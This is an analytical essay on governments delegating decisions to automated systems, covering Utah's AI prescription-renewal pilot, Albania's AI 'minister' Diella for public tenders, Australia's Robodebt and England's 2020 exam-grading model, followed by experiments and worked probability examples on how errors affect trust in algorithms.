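Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had started, although Doctronic's proposal had presented it as a chance for the board to learn and develop policy. On 20 April, 11 of the board's 14 members called for its immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every renewal is a clinical decision, because a doctor has to check for side effects and new drug interactions and decide whether the medicine still works. Without these checks, patients may stay on unsuitable treatment for months or years.

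The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, that a doctor was still checking every renewal, and that the board's role was advisory. Their reply answered the concern about current patients but not the one about phase three, when most renewals would go out without a doctor's review. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the five-member board overseeing the pilot consisted of AI specialists and included no doctors.

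Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes laws to license medical AI, attributed the resistance mainly to health workers' economic fears. Doctors do have an income to protect, but they were also right about some of the drugs. In its May memorandum, the Office acknowledged that members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had raised specific concerns. It proposed removing from the list flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat that had passed both the company's review and an outside review by doctors and pharmacists before launch. It also proposed that the chatbot ask patients on certain blood thinners about signs of bleeding, and that these patients have current laboratory results on file. By July the state had removed several drugs, including one for irregular heartbeat.

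The same memorandum recommended encouraging patients to share their medical records but not requiring it. The Office conceded that past records matter most in long-term illness. It argued against a requirement because pharmacists and telehealth doctors already renew prescriptions without full records, and because about 22% of Utah adults have no regular primary care provider. Those adults might benefit most from the service, but they are also the least likely to have a doctor who would notice a mistake.

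The Office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which claimed that the company could not be held liable for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. It proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the company had malpractice insurance that held the AI to the same standard as a doctor. TechTarget reported that Michelle Mello of Stanford found the contract itself unclear about the company's accountability if a prescribing error injured a patient.

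### Narrowed but not stopped

Seven months into the pilot, the state had neither stopped it nor moved it beyond phase one. It had shortened the list of drugs and set up a joint working group with the medical board. Doctronic still wants to expand. Its founders hope to add some injectable drugs and, in low-risk cases, new prescriptions such as antibiotics. They have also talked to regulators in Arizona.

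The original 12 months ended in late October 2026. The agreement allows one extension of up to a year, which Doctronic had to request at least 30 days before the original period ended. The reports in The Philadelphia Inquirer and Fierce Healthcare were published before that deadline, so they don't cover whether Utah granted an extension.

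## Albania: an AI "minister" for public tenders

Utah planned to give Doctronic's chatbot more freedom in stages, once doctors had checked its work, whereas Albania gave its AI system a cabinet title from the start. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented the cabinet for his fourth term, which included an AI system called Diella ("sun" in Albanian). AP quoted him describing it as a cabinet member "who is not present physically but has been created virtually".

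Diella was to handle public tenders, in which companies compete for state contracts such as building roads or supplying hospitals. anticor.world (2025) reported that it would choose the winner of every tender. Ministries would hand over these decisions step by step, according to Particle.news' *Albania Appoints AI ‘Minister’ Diella to Run Public Tenders*, and Rama promised tenders "100% free of corruption". He calls Albania a country of cousins, where everybody knows somebody, whereas software has no relatives to favour. According to El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026), he also said that technology does not accept coffees or fear reprisals.

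### A record in different work

Diella had been the assistant on e-Albania, the government's online services portal, since January 2025, answering questions and guiding people through forms. Officials said that by the time of the appointment it had helped issue about 36,600 digital documents and provide nearly 1,000 services.

This work may have reduced petty corruption. According to Antena 3's *Albania a creat un „ministru AI” anticorupție*, which relays a January 2026 New York Times report, it ended an old practice of bribing officials for quick documents and appointments. But officials can usually check on file whether someone is entitled to a birth certificate, while running a tender requires judging whether a cheap bid for a bridge is a bargain or a sign that the builder will cut corners. None of the government's figures concerned tenders, and a count of documents doesn't show how often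 the assistant made a mistake.

The government could have produced better evidence by running Diella on a few hundred past tenders, including some that investigators later found to be rigged, and publishing how many of the rigged ones it caught and how many honest winners it wrongly flagged. Mario Monti also took office in Italy before he had any results there, but Italians could at least look at his record in Brussels.

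### In law, the minister is Rama

The law firm Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* describes the appointment as symbolic and notes that Albania's constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent citizens over 18. President Bajram Begaj seems to have found a way around this requirement. Tirana Times reported that Article 3 of his decree appointing Rama as prime minister also made Rama directly responsible for Diella, the AI "minister". A lawyer told DW that an AI minister has no constitutional basis.

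The opposition called the appointment ridiculous and unconstitutional. When Rama presented Diella in parliament, opposition members banged their fists on their desks, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* reports that the avatar said in a video reply to critics that the constitution "does not speak of chromosomes, flesh, or blood". The opposition also took the matter to the Constitutional Court, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026), but no ruling is publicly known.

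In a separate case, the actor Anila Bisha says the government used her face and voice for the avatar without permission. DW reported that she was seeking €1 million in damages. The government denies misusing her likeness.

Opposition politicians also asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or helped someone commit fraud, and whether it would be the programmer. The decree settles who is politically responsible, but ABC Color reported a year later that nobody had said who would be legally responsible. A company that lost a tender might not know whether to complain about the prime minister, the official who supervised the software or the firm that supplied the model.

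### The agency that built it

The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built Diella with Microsoft by adapting an OpenAI model. AKSHI runs the state's digital infrastructure and, as Anliker writes, reports directly to Rama.

On 16 December 2025, three months after the appointment, Albania's special prosecutors for corruption and organized crime (SPAK) announced a case against eight people. AKSHI's director and deputy director went under house arrest, according to Tirana Times (2025). Prosecutors suspect them of belonging to a criminal group that systematically manipulated the agency's tenders. Politiko's *A criminal group at the head of the AKSHI* reported that SPAK accuses two businessmen, Ergys Agasi and Ermal Beqiraj, of creating the group and of using violence and hostage-taking.

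IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) summarizes more details that the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists, published that year. Prosecutors accuse senior officials of taking kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. They also suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew his appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. The authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles, bank accounts and cash.

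These are still allegations. As of August 2026, prosecutors had charged the director, her deputy and two owners of technology companies, but had not indicted anyone. Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders. Stories that Diella was under investigation are false. They began as satire, and Tirana Times found that the portal Pravda had republished them as news at least five times, weeks before SPAK announced the real case.

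The investigation has since grown. Police arrested Agasi in late August, and Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026) reported that the allegations went beyond procurement. By November, prosecutors were considering organized crime charges against the country's former intelligence chief, according to Tirana Times' *Albania’s Former Spy Chief Faces New Corruption and Money Laundering Investigation* (2026).

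### How the promise shrank

Rama's original promise was hard to reconcile with how AKSHI planned to use the software. Enio Kaso, the agency's director of AI, explained that the system would work on four stages of a tender, with human experts signing off each one. El País quotes Rama as saying that tenders would be completely free of corruption, but also that the government was delegating only the fast processing of data to Diella, not final decisions. Officials could therefore still take bribes when making those decisions.

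The dates slipped as well. In January 2026 the New York Times wrote that Diella would soon evaluate bidders. In September the head of the procurement agency said that Diella's role was still in development, according to ABC Color. *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, from the government's Media and Information Agency, reports that in 2026 the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, aimed to bring AI into procurement by autumn 2027. That would be two years after Rama put Diella in his cabinet.

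On 17 November 2026 the government presented a new procurement model in which one specialized state body plans and carries out purchases for ministries. The public broadcaster's report, *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (Kalemi, 2026), still called Diella a minister in its headline. But the government's own account, *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* (Media and Information Agency), states that humans will continue to make the decisions. Rama said there that the government was ready to start building the new electronic system and was preparing Diella to help with every stage.

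He also announced a second AI system, Gjoni, which will join Diella and focus on a range of procurement processes. He expects losing companies to want to check every page of a tender and said they would be able to do so by hand. Albeu quotes him as saying that, contrary to what people heard at the beginning, "the process will not be closed off on Diella's screen".

Nothing on the public record shows that Diella has scored a bid or chosen a winner in any tender. In its video message for the November event, reported in 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, the avatar also presented procurement as a future task. It again cited its record on e-Albania, with more than 3 million interactions and over 160,000 documents since January 2025. If the document count is comparable with the one given at the appointment, the assistant's output rose from about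 150 documents a day to nearly 290. People are evidently using it, but that doesn't show how it would handle a tender. Diella's work on tenders has not begun, so it has apparently harmed nobody, unlike the automated debt and exam-grading schemes in Australia and Britain.

### What software could change

The government's best argument is that software would leave officials with fewer chances to favour a friend. An official who wants a particular firm to win rarely has to falsify the scores, since each of the stages that Kaso listed offers an easier way:

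| Stage | How an official could favour a firm |
|---|---|
| Drafting contract terms | Describe a product that only one firm sells |
| Setting eligibility criteria | Demand experience that only one firm has |
| Setting the price limit | Set it high enough to pay for a kickback |
| Verifying documents | Reject a rival over a missing paper |

Three of these happen before any bid arrives, so a system that only ranked bids impartially would apply the criteria correctly and still pick the favoured firm. Software that drafts the terms could do more. If the draft specifies a pump weighing under 50 kilograms and an official changes this to exactly 47.5, a log could preserve the change for a prosecutor or rival firm to find. An official who refused to explain the change would at least look suspicious. This would work even if the official kept the final say, so Rama's more modest plan could still reduce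 corruption.

It would also help Albania's bid to join the European Union, which Rama wants to complete by 2030. The EU demands progress against corruption. Its November 2025 report found some progress, but also found that corruption was still widespread in vulnerable sectors. In his November speech, Rama defended the existing system with figures. The share of procurement procedures that involved direct negotiation without a public notice fell from 31% in 2012 to 2.4% last year. Only 23% of contracts attracted a single bid, against 32.3% in the EU. SIGMA, a programme of the EU and the OECD that assesses public administration, gave Albania's procurement 81 points out of 100, the highest score in the region.

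None of these results came from Diella, and they are weaker evidence against corruption than they seem. Both percentages count a tender as competitive even if an official wrote the terms to suit one firm and three others bid in vain. They are also based on the number of contracts, not their value, so a large road tunnel counts as much as an order for printer paper.

Rama compared procurement scandals to a failed operation that becomes national news while 60,000 successful operations a year go unnoticed. This is a reasonable argument from performance, provided that failures come to light. People notice when a patient dies on the operating table, but a well-rigged tender looks like a fair one, and its organizers may go to great lengths to hide the rigging.

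### A screen for the same people?

Critics think Diella could make corruption harder to see. Jorida Tabaku, an opposition member of parliament, told El País that if the system behind such tools lacks integrity, AI may become a black box that centralizes power. AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* describes the usual form of collusion, in which an official accepts an inflated bid and the company returns part of the money. That requires an official to put their name to the choice. Whoever controls the software could arrange the same result for every tender at once by changing how it weighs price against experience, and then say the algorithm decided.

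AKSHI's secrecy does not help dispel this fear. Transitions reports that the agency strictly limits what it discloses about its systems, citing national security and the protection of critical infrastructure. These limits are at odds with the government's presentation of Diella as a way to make the state transparent.

Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls Diella a smokescreen for a plan to embezzle money. The evidence so far doesn't support this. Prosecutors accuse the people who ran the agency of rigging its ordinary contracts, but nobody has shown that they created Diella as a cover or tampered with it. The Lowy Institute's criticism is more cautious. It uses the phrase "avatar democracy" for a system in which accountability becomes a performance. That fits what has happened, since the avatar has addressed parliament and presented reforms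 but has not yet done the job its title describes.

### Trusting the people who run it

To believe the promise of an incorruptible minister, Albanians had to trust the software more than the officials it would replace. But they could not inspect the software, and it had no record in tenders, so they had to rely on AKSHI, the agency that built it. If a bidder thinks there is a one in three chance that AKSHI's staff would interfere with the system, she can't reasonably be more than two-thirds sure that they left a particular result alone, however good the software is.

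A track record would help only if someone outside the agency evaluated the system's decisions. Tender awards are harder to evaluate than hurricane forecasts because no later measurement shows which company should have won. An independent body could still check how prices compare with those of similar contracts elsewhere, how often contracts run over budget, and how many appeals succeed.

The public institution with the clearest record against corruption in this period is SPAK, which has brought cases against a former president and the mayor of Tirana. International IDEA's *Albania* (2025) reports that on 31 October 2025 SPAK announced the indictment of the deputy prime minister, Belinda Balluku, accusing her of manipulating procurement for a €190 million tunnel. Charges do not prove guilt, but anyone can follow the cases to see whether the courts agree with the prosecutors. The EU's report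 credited SPAK with positive results against high-level corruption.

Rama's promise that companies may check tenders by hand is therefore more useful than the original claim. A bidder who can read the terms, the scores and the reasons for them does not have to trust AKSHI or Diella. But she still has to feel safe enough to complain, and prosecutors allege that the entrepreneur in the AKSHI case received death threats over his appeals.

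## Robodebt and the 2020 exam grades: automated decisions that were withdrawn

Diella has yet to decide a tender, but other governments have let automated systems make decisions about hundreds of thousands of people and then had to reverse them. Between 2015 and 2019, under a scheme known as Robodebt, Australia demanded repayment of welfare debts that it had no legal basis to claim. In August 2020, England gave school leavers exam grades calculated by a statistical model. Neither scheme used AI in today's sense. Robodebt relied on simple division, and the English model could have been run in a spreadsheet.

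The two cases show what can happen when a government defends automated decisions as money-saving or accurate and the defence fails. They are weaker evidence about earned authority, because neither system had a track record. People complied because the benefits agency could take their money and because universities wanted the official grades.

### A debt that came from averaging

Australian unemployment and student benefits depend on a person's earnings in each fortnight, which recipients report fortnightly. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia judgment that approved the first settlement with the victims, describes how Robodebt checked these reports. The system took the income the tax office had on record for a longer period, often a whole year, spread it evenly over the fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported.

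Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A casual hotel cleaner earns A$1,600 a fortnight from July to December. Her shifts stop in January, and she claims the benefit until the tax year ends in June.

| Per fortnight | July–December | January–June |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | $1,600 | $0 |
| What averaging assumed | $800 | $800 |
| Benefit she received | None claimed | $500 |
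| Benefit due on the averaged income | None claimed | $150 |

She truthfully reported no earnings from January on. But averaging spreads her $20,800 over all 26 fortnights, and with earnings of $800 a fortnight she would have qualified for only $150. The system calculates that she was overpaid $350 in each of 13 fortnights and bills her for $4,550 that she does not owe.

Before sending the bill, the system sent the person a letter asking her to confirm or correct her income by a deadline. If she sent too little evidence, or none, it used the average. The agency in effect made recipients prove that they did not owe the money. Some letters concerned jobs from several years earlier, and many people struggled to find the payslips.

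Few recipients with earnings had the stable income that Robodebt assumed. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the benefit records for the official inquiry, wrote on Austaxpolicy that among recipients with earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments and about 5% of those on the main unemployment benefit had a stable income over the year. Some of the people it billed had probably received too much, but the averages could not show which ones.

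### Four years of complaints

According to the Federal Court, the government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. Robodebt ran from July 2015 to November 2019, although it was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016.

By May 2017 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed benefit decisions, had rejected Robodebt's income averaging in about 29 cases. Each ruling helped only the person who had brought the case. The government neither changed the method nor appealed to a court, which could have settled the question for everyone. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), the official inquiry, recommended publishing the tribunal's important first-level rulings on social security so that people with the same problem could find them.

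A test case ended the practice. Deanna Amato had worked full-time for half a tax year and then claimed a student benefit, much like the cleaner. Victoria Legal Aid reports that the agency charged her $2,754, sent the letters to an old address, and seized her tax refund before she knew about the debt. In November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was invalid and stopped raising debts based on averages alone. It later cancelled the averaged debts and promised refunds. Scott Morrison, the prime minister, who had been social services minister when the scheme began, apologised in June 2020.

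In 2021 the judge who approved the settlement thought the evidence pointed to a massive "stuff-up" rather than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission, which had the power to obtain internal documents, reached a harsher conclusion in 2023. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, quotes the commissioner on "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. According to the preface, the ombudsman, the tribunal and two other watchdogs had failed to hinder the scheme. Albanese's statement as prime minister, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quotes the commission's finding that people were "traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money". The harm included suicides, which several families attributed to the demands.

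The savings did not materialise either. The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* reported that the government had promoted the scheme as a way to recover $1.7 billion. It paid a first settlement of $112 million. The victims' lawyers appealed after the Royal Commission's revelations, and in June 2026 the Federal Court approved another $475 million. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reported that about 125,000 people had registered for a share, which works out at an average of $3,800 each. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, people who choose a fixed sum should receive it between October 2026 and March 2027, while those who want an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

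SBS News puts the total cost above $2.4 billion. Most of that is the $1.76 billion in debts that the government had no right to collect and later cancelled or refunded. The two settlements total $587 million.

### Grades from a formula

England cancelled its exams on 18 March 2020 because of the pandemic. Pupils finishing school still needed grades for their A-levels, the exams on which British universities base their offers. The regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to submit the grade each pupil would most likely have achieved and to rank the pupils in each subject from strongest to weakest.

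The teachers were generous. Dickens, in *Ofqual predicts slightly better results this year*, reported that their A-level grades were about 12 percentage points higher than the previous year's results. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, had instructed Ofqual to keep the spread of grades similar to earlier years, so it overruled the teachers with a model. For each subject in each school, the model estimated the share of pupils at each grade, roughly as

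share this year = past share + *r* × (expected share this year − expected share in past years)

The past share came from the school's results over the previous three years. The expected shares were based on how pupils across the country with similar earlier exam results, usually from age 16, tended to do. This meant a school with an unusually strong year group could get more high grades. The factor *r* was the proportion of pupils whose earlier results Ofqual could find.

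Suppose a class has 20 pupils, in a school where 20% of chemistry pupils usually got an A or better. Earlier results suggest that 30% of this class should do so, compared with 25% of previous classes. If *r* is 1, the model allows 20 + (30 − 25) = 25%, or five pupils, and gives those grades to the five whom the teacher ranked highest. If the teacher had submitted eight As, the pupils ranked sixth, seventh and eighth drop to a B. If one pupil in 20 usually failed, the lowest-ranked pupil might fail, even if the teacher had expected a D.

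On results day, 13 August, it emerged that the model had lowered about 39% of the A-level grades teachers had submitted and raised about 2%. Most reductions were by one grade, but about 3% of all grades fell by two.

Ofqual could reasonably call the national results accurate, since they were only slightly better than the year before. The model was much less reliable for individuals. Ofqual had tested it by trying to reproduce the 2019 grades, but teachers had not ranked pupils that year, so the test ranked them by their actual results. The teachers' rankings used in 2020 must have been less accurate.

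### Who lost most

The model failed most obviously when a strong pupil attended a school with weak past results. If nobody there had earned an A* in chemistry in the previous three years, the formula made one unlikely or impossible, however highly the teacher rated this year's best pupil.

Ofqual kept the teachers' grades for classes of about five or fewer, because past results are a poor guide to how so few students will do. For classes of up to about 15, it combined the teachers' grades with the statistical model's. Fee-paying schools have more small classes, and their share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points on the year before, compared with about 2 points at state comprehensives and 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges.

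Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) compared teachers' grades with final grades across social groups and found similar adjustments overall, so the common summary that the model marked down the poor is too simple. Better-off pupils lost more at A and A*, while poorer pupils lost more at the lower grades. Ofqual was assessing its own model, but its result does not contradict the school figures, which compare final grades with the previous year's results instead of with teachers' grades. Averages for whole social groups also hide the few exceptional pupils whom the formula treated worst.

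Pupils protested outside the education ministry, and ministers first defended the grades. Scotland had already dropped its adjustments on 11 August, and England did the same on 17 August, four days after its results day. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) refers to the new rule, which gave each pupil the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one.

The replacement grades were probably less accurate on average, since teachers had submitted far more high grades than a normal year produces. But they left no pupil worse off than the model had, so almost nobody protested, although universities had to find room for thousands more students. The public evidently cared less about how many grades were wrong than about who was harmed by the mistakes.

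### Why one lasted years and the other four days

An A-level pupil could see the mistake at once, because after results day her school could tell her which grade her teacher had submitted, and the teacher could compare the whole class. A Robodebt letter gave its recipient only the amount of the alleged debt and a deadline. She might reasonably have assumed that she had filled in a form wrongly, or that the tax office knew better than she did.

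Students in England also all received their grades on the same morning, and their university places depended on those grades within days. Results for 16-year-olds were due a week later and would have angered a second, larger group of families. Robodebt's 433,000 victims received their demands over more than four years, an average of roughly 8,000 a month. They had no common deadline and at first no easy way to find each other.

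These differences explain the first 18 months of Robodebt better than the last three years. Newspapers were reporting many complaints by the end of 2016, and officials knew about the tribunal's rulings soon afterwards. The scheme probably continued after that because of who its victims were. The Federal Court described many of them as marginalised or vulnerable and poorly placed to challenge a debt, and some told the court of their shame at being wrongly branded welfare cheats. Politicians could defend the scheme as a crackdown on people who took too much, but nobody could plausibly make a similar accusation against 18-year-olds who had not been allowed to sit an exam. The government also needed the votes of many of those students' parents.

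Withdrawal was also easier in England because the teachers' grades were already on file and going back to them cost the Treasury little. Ending Robodebt meant giving up expected savings, paying refunds and admitting that the government had acted unlawfully. Two cases cannot show which of these factors mattered most, since nearly all of them made withdrawal easier in England. A scheme that affected welfare recipients all at once, or one that affected middle-class families gradually, would be a more informative comparison.

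### Who took the blame

Without polls that asked people the same question before and after each failure, the evidence on trust is mostly indirect and consists of what voters, ministers and agencies did.

In England, the prime minister, Boris Johnson, told pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades, though the model had done roughly what his education secretary, Gavin Williamson, had asked for. Ofqual's chief regulator resigned, and the ministry's most senior civil servant lost his job. Williamson stayed in office for another year. When he cancelled exams again in January 2021, he said the government would trust teachers rather than algorithms, and teachers alone decided that summer's grades.

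The distrust didn't extend to statistics in general. Once exams returned, exam boards again used pupils' earlier results to help decide how many marks earned each grade. Pupils seem to accept this because the marks come from their own papers. The formula can shift a grade boundary, but it no longer affects how pupils rank against each other.

Australia's governing coalition won the May 2019 election while Robodebt was running, six months before it conceded the Amato case. It lost power in 2022 for many reasons besides Robodebt. Services Australia remained in charge of benefits. It was also still exchanging data with the tax office in 2023, since the Royal Commission's recommendations call for legal advice on those exchanges. According to The Independent, the head of the country's main welfare council complained that those who designed and authorised the scheme had not been held accountable.

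### Can one failure bring down trust in AI?

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that AI systems are more vulnerable to failure than older institutions. A state draws its legitimacy from a constitution and elections, whereas people accept an AI system's decisions because it seems neutral and efficient. One conspicuous failure can therefore destroy trust in the whole system. A government in trouble can explain itself, apologise or change its leaders, but an AI system cannot. The paper's examples include the A-level model.

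These cases partly fit the idea of performance legitimacy. Ofqual dropped its 2020 grading model after four days but survived with a new chief regulator. Central banks also kept their powers, as the law allowed, after badly missing their inflation targets.

Robodebt fits the paper's prediction much less well. The system ran for four years and made the same mistake hundreds of thousands of times. By then its victims had little reason to trust it, but the agency could take their tax refunds anyway. An older institution outlasted the failing system, as the paper would predict, but it had also kept the system going by giving it the power to collect and ignoring the rulings against it.

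The paper's cases also ended differently. Amazon scrapped a recruitment tool that marked down women's CVs, but the paper says a biased American healthcare algorithm needed redesigning, which is a form of repair. The paper also describes a British welfare system that wrongly flagged about 200,000 genuine claims as possible fraud, and says that officials paused parts of it but kept its logic in use. That was in 2024, four years after the A-level reversal in the same country. The paper also argues that AI becomes hard to remove once organisations have built their work around it. If so, trust in a system may collapse without anyone being able to stop using it, which would be worse than the quick downfall the paper describes.

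I also question the comparison between a single model and a whole state. Governments drop human-made policies after they fail, too. Britain abandoned its poll tax, a flat local charge, soon after riots in 1990, and few people concluded that human officials could no longer set taxes.

 A fair test would compare the A-level model with one policy, and a state with the use of AI in general.

The Royal Commission recommended safeguards for automated decisions rather than an end to them: a clear way for people to have decisions reviewed, plain explanations of how the systems work, published algorithms and a body to audit them. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues recommend much the same. With these safeguards, the cleaner could have read that the system divided her yearly income by 26, and an auditor could have counted how often the result was wrong.

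## Experiments on trust after good results and after errors

Robodebt and the 2020 exam grades left only indirect evidence of how mistakes change trust. Experimenters can get some direct evidence by showing one group an algorithm's mistakes, hiding them from another group, and comparing what the two groups do next. Psychologists have done this with forecasts. Political scientists have mostly described a government that decides with or without AI and asked people how legitimate that seems.

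### Watching an algorithm get it wrong

People often choose a human forecaster over a better statistical one. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named this habit and looked for a cause. They cite a review of 136 studies of human health and behaviour, which found that algorithms outperformed human forecasters by 10% on average.

In their first study, 361 people in a university laboratory played the part of an admissions officer at a business school. They read eight facts about each past applicant, such as test scores, work experience and interview quality. They predicted how the student had ranked among classmates on a measure that combined grades, classmates' respect and later success at work. The researchers had built a statistical model from the same data. Three of the four groups first went through 15 practice applicants and learned each one's true rank.

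| Group | What people saw in the practice rounds |
|---|---|
| Control | Nothing, as they skipped the practice |
| Human | Their own forecasts and the true ranks |
| Model | The model's forecasts and the true ranks |
| Model and human | Both sets of forecasts and the true ranks |

Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on their own forecasts or the model's for all of the next ten applicants. Each forecast within five percentiles of the truth earned a dollar.

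People who had watched the model were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it beat a human. Dietvorst and his co-authors found the same in four more studies, bringing the total to 2,367 people. In one of them, the human alternative was an anonymous earlier participant, so pride in one's own forecasts can't be the whole explanation. Two others ran online and asked people to estimate the ranks of American states. The online results are somewhat weaker evidence because about 15% of the people who started left before the key question, while hardly anyone did in the laboratory.

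The proposed cause is that people forgive a person more readily than a machine for the same mistake. A driver who loses 20 minutes to a detour she chose will usually think little of it, but she may stop using her satnav if it chose the detour.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that people in the control groups chose the model more often than the human. People trusted the model before they had any evidence about its performance, and seeing that it was better than the human but imperfect made them trust it less. This challenges the expectation that a good record builds trust.

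But participants saw only a short record. They got no further results during the ten paid forecasts and could not switch. The study shows how people react to a new algorithm's first mistakes, but it gives little evidence about whether they would have come back to it after a few weeks of good forecasts.

### Taking an algorithm's advice

Logg and colleagues found that people tended to favour advice from an algorithm. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph, were advised that it was 163 pounds, and guessed again. Some read that an algorithm had calculated this figure from earlier participants' guesses, and others read that it was the average of those guesses. Both descriptions were true, and the real weight was 164 pounds.

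The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Someone who first guesses 143 pounds, is advised 163, and then guesses 153 has moved half of the way to the advice, so her weight on advice is 0.5. The average weight on advice was 0.45 among people who thought the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 among those who thought it came from other people. With a first guess of 143 pounds, these averages would lead to final guesses of about 152 and 149. The difference between the averages is 0.42 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call small to medium.

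Both groups probably gave the advice too little weight. On average, it is best to give even one random stranger's guess as much weight as your own, and this advice was the average of 415 people's guesses.

People also preferred the algorithm for forecasts of songs' chart positions (215 people) and of how attractive one stranger would find another (286 people). When the team asked 199 researchers in the field to predict how people would respond in the attraction task, the researchers expected the opposite.

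The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, so some of what looks like distrust of machines is confidence in oneself. National security professionals who make forecasts regularly followed the algorithm less than lay people did, which made them less accurate. Unlike these professionals, the hurricane specialists who came to rely on Google's model had a season of its scores to compare with their own.

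The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. In the weight task at least, Logg's volunteers had not seen the algorithm make a mistake, and neither had the control groups that favoured the model in the earlier studies. Mistakes also don't always put people off. Logg and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Dijkstra in which people still preferred a computer's arguments about logic problems to a human's, even after they saw the computer err.

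Both teams used simple statistical methods that produced only a number. People might trust a chatbot more because it gives reasons in fluent prose, and they might find its mistakes harder to spot, so these effect sizes are a poor guide to how people will treat chatbots.

### What one mistake should do to trust

Some loss of trust after an error is reasonable. Suppose a council uses software to process parking permits. The software is either sound and gets 1% of cases wrong, or flawed and gets 20% wrong. An observer is 95% sure that it is sound, but it gets the first case she sees wrong.

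Of 10,000 observers in her position, about 9,500 would be watching sound software, and 95 of those would see a mistake in the first case. The other 500 would be watching flawed software, and 100 of those would see a mistake. So 95 of the 195 observers who see a mistake would be watching sound software, and her confidence should fall from 95% to 49%.

The same mistake should bother a user much less if she has seen many correct cases first. Flawed software would get through 50 cases without an error only about once in 70,000 attempts, so after 50 correct cases she has almost ruled out that the software is flawed.

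| Correct cases before the mistake | Confidence just before it | Confidence just after it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 49% |
| 5 | 98% | 73% |
| 10 | 99.4% | 89% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 98.5% |
| 50 | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |

An observer who sees the mistake first and then 50 correct cases ends up exactly as confident as one who sees the mistake last. But if the first observer gives up on the software when her confidence is at 49% and sees no more of its results, her doubt becomes permanent, however good the software is. An early mistake can therefore ruin a sound system's reputation even if everyone reasons well. This is an argument for trial periods like Utah's first phase, in which doctors see the early errors and keep checking the results as part of their job.

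How much trust an error destroys also depends heavily on what the observer expected. Suppose she thinks sound software makes one mistake in 1,000 cases. If it makes a mistake in the first case, her confidence that it is sound falls from 95% to 9%. She may expect less of officials, and think that a competent one gets a tenth of cases wrong and an incompetent one a fifth. The same mistake by an official then lowers her confidence in his competence only from 95% to 90%. People who expect machines to be nearly perfect will therefore lose faith in them faster, even if they have no prejudice against machines.

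High expectations can't excuse the participants who saw both records, though. Someone who saw the model outperform her over 15 applicants should let her pay depend on it, even if she had hoped it would do better. Those participants seem to have considered whether the model was good instead of whether it was better than the alternative, which is what their earnings depended on.

The calculation also assumes that the observer notices every mistake, which is often untrue of government decisions. Someone who received a false Robodebt letter and assumed the debt was genuine, for example, counted a wrong decision as a right one. If an observer notices only one mistake in ten, 50 cases with no apparent mistakes are much weaker evidence. If she then notices a mistake, her confidence falls from 98% to 71%, whereas the confidence of an observer who notices every mistake would hardly change. A long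 record of apparent success should therefore protect trust only where people would have noticed failures.

Real systems also change. Fifty correct decisions by last year's version are only partial evidence about this year's, so an observer who hears of a major update should become less sure again. Some mistakes are also stronger evidence of unreliability than others. Software that rejects a permit because of a smudged signature may still be sound, but software that issues a permit to someone who died decades ago is probably not checking its records. A person who loses more trust over the second mistake is using information that the simple calculation leaves out.

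### Having some control

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people use an imperfect algorithm more readily if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Designers could use this finding when people avoid a good algorithm.

It is also a reason for caution. An admissions officer who can adjust each of the model's forecasts by only a few points has little influence on who gets in, yet she may feel that the decision is hers. If the public reacts the same way, a government could get people to accept an AI system by adding a human step that changes almost nothing.

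### When the AI decides for everyone

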